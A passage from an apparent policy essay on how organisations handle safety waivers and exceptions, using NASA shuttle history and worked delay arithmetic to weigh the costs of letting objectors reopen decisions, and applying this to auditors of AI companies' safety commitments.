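| Auditors under the accord | Depends on their contracts and the coming standards | Not settled | Not settled |

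None of the published terms requires a company to give its assessors a list of exceptions. Amodei's September proposal came closest, since the evaluators were to verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments". With little extra work, a company could amend its existing agreements so that assessors receive this list, along with any decisions that a requirement did not apply.

Even with a list, auditors need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies do not yet make structured claims about safety that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove. An auditor can establish that testers ran 10 of 50 problems, but would find it much harder to audit a claim that the safeguards "sufficiently minimise" a risk, because two competent auditors could disagree about what would count as a departure.

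### The case against easy reopening

If too many people can reopen a waiver, projects may never finish. Suppose ten people can each stop a release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so without a good reason. If they decide independently, each release has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one needless delay.

Whether such delays are worthwhile depends on what the objectors catch. A company might have 50 exceptions, one of them dangerous. If its objectors have an 80 per cent chance of challenging the dangerous one and also challenge 10 per cent of the harmless ones, they will cause an average of 5.7 holds, or about seven for every dangerous exception caught. If each hold lasts two weeks and they come one after another, the company loses about 14 weeks for each dangerous exception it catches. That delay is reasonable if it prevents the loss of a crew, but much too long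 if it prevents only a minor fault that engineers could fix after release.

The company can reduce the delay by answering objections faster. If someone had to reply within two days, the same seven holds would add up to two weeks. It could also reserve automatic holds for serious exceptions and leave objections to minor ones until the exception expires, when it would come back for a decision anyway.

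The same people may also keep fighting a decision they lost. An organisation could stop most repeat challenges by requiring new evidence before it reopens a waiver, but this would also protect approvals that were wrong from the start. An engineer who noticed that the O-ring leak check made holes in the putty, for example, might have had no new data, only a better interpretation of the existing data. A fairer rule would let each person challenge the original reasoning once and require new evidence after that.

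If waivers are easy to reopen, people may also avoid recording exceptions, as they may when approval is slow. This is probably the best argument for limiting reopening, because an unrecorded exception is harder to reopen than a recorded one protected by a strict rule. Organisations can reduce this temptation by letting the people who can reopen waivers also challenge decisions that a requirement does not apply.

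Another danger is that nobody feels responsible. A project manager may take less care if she assumes that the technical authority will catch her mistakes, while the authority assumes that she has done the analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice, since they add complexity and can cause failures of their own. It still wanted an independent authority over waivers, and proposed that this authority own the requirements so that engineers would know exactly whose decision a waiver was.

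The same approach can work for reopening. Many people may have the right to object, and a few may have the power to impose a short hold, but one named person should decide whether the exception continues. Griffin's 2006 launch decision met that standard. His two most senior safety and engineering officials had told him not to launch, and everyone knew the decision to go ahead was his.
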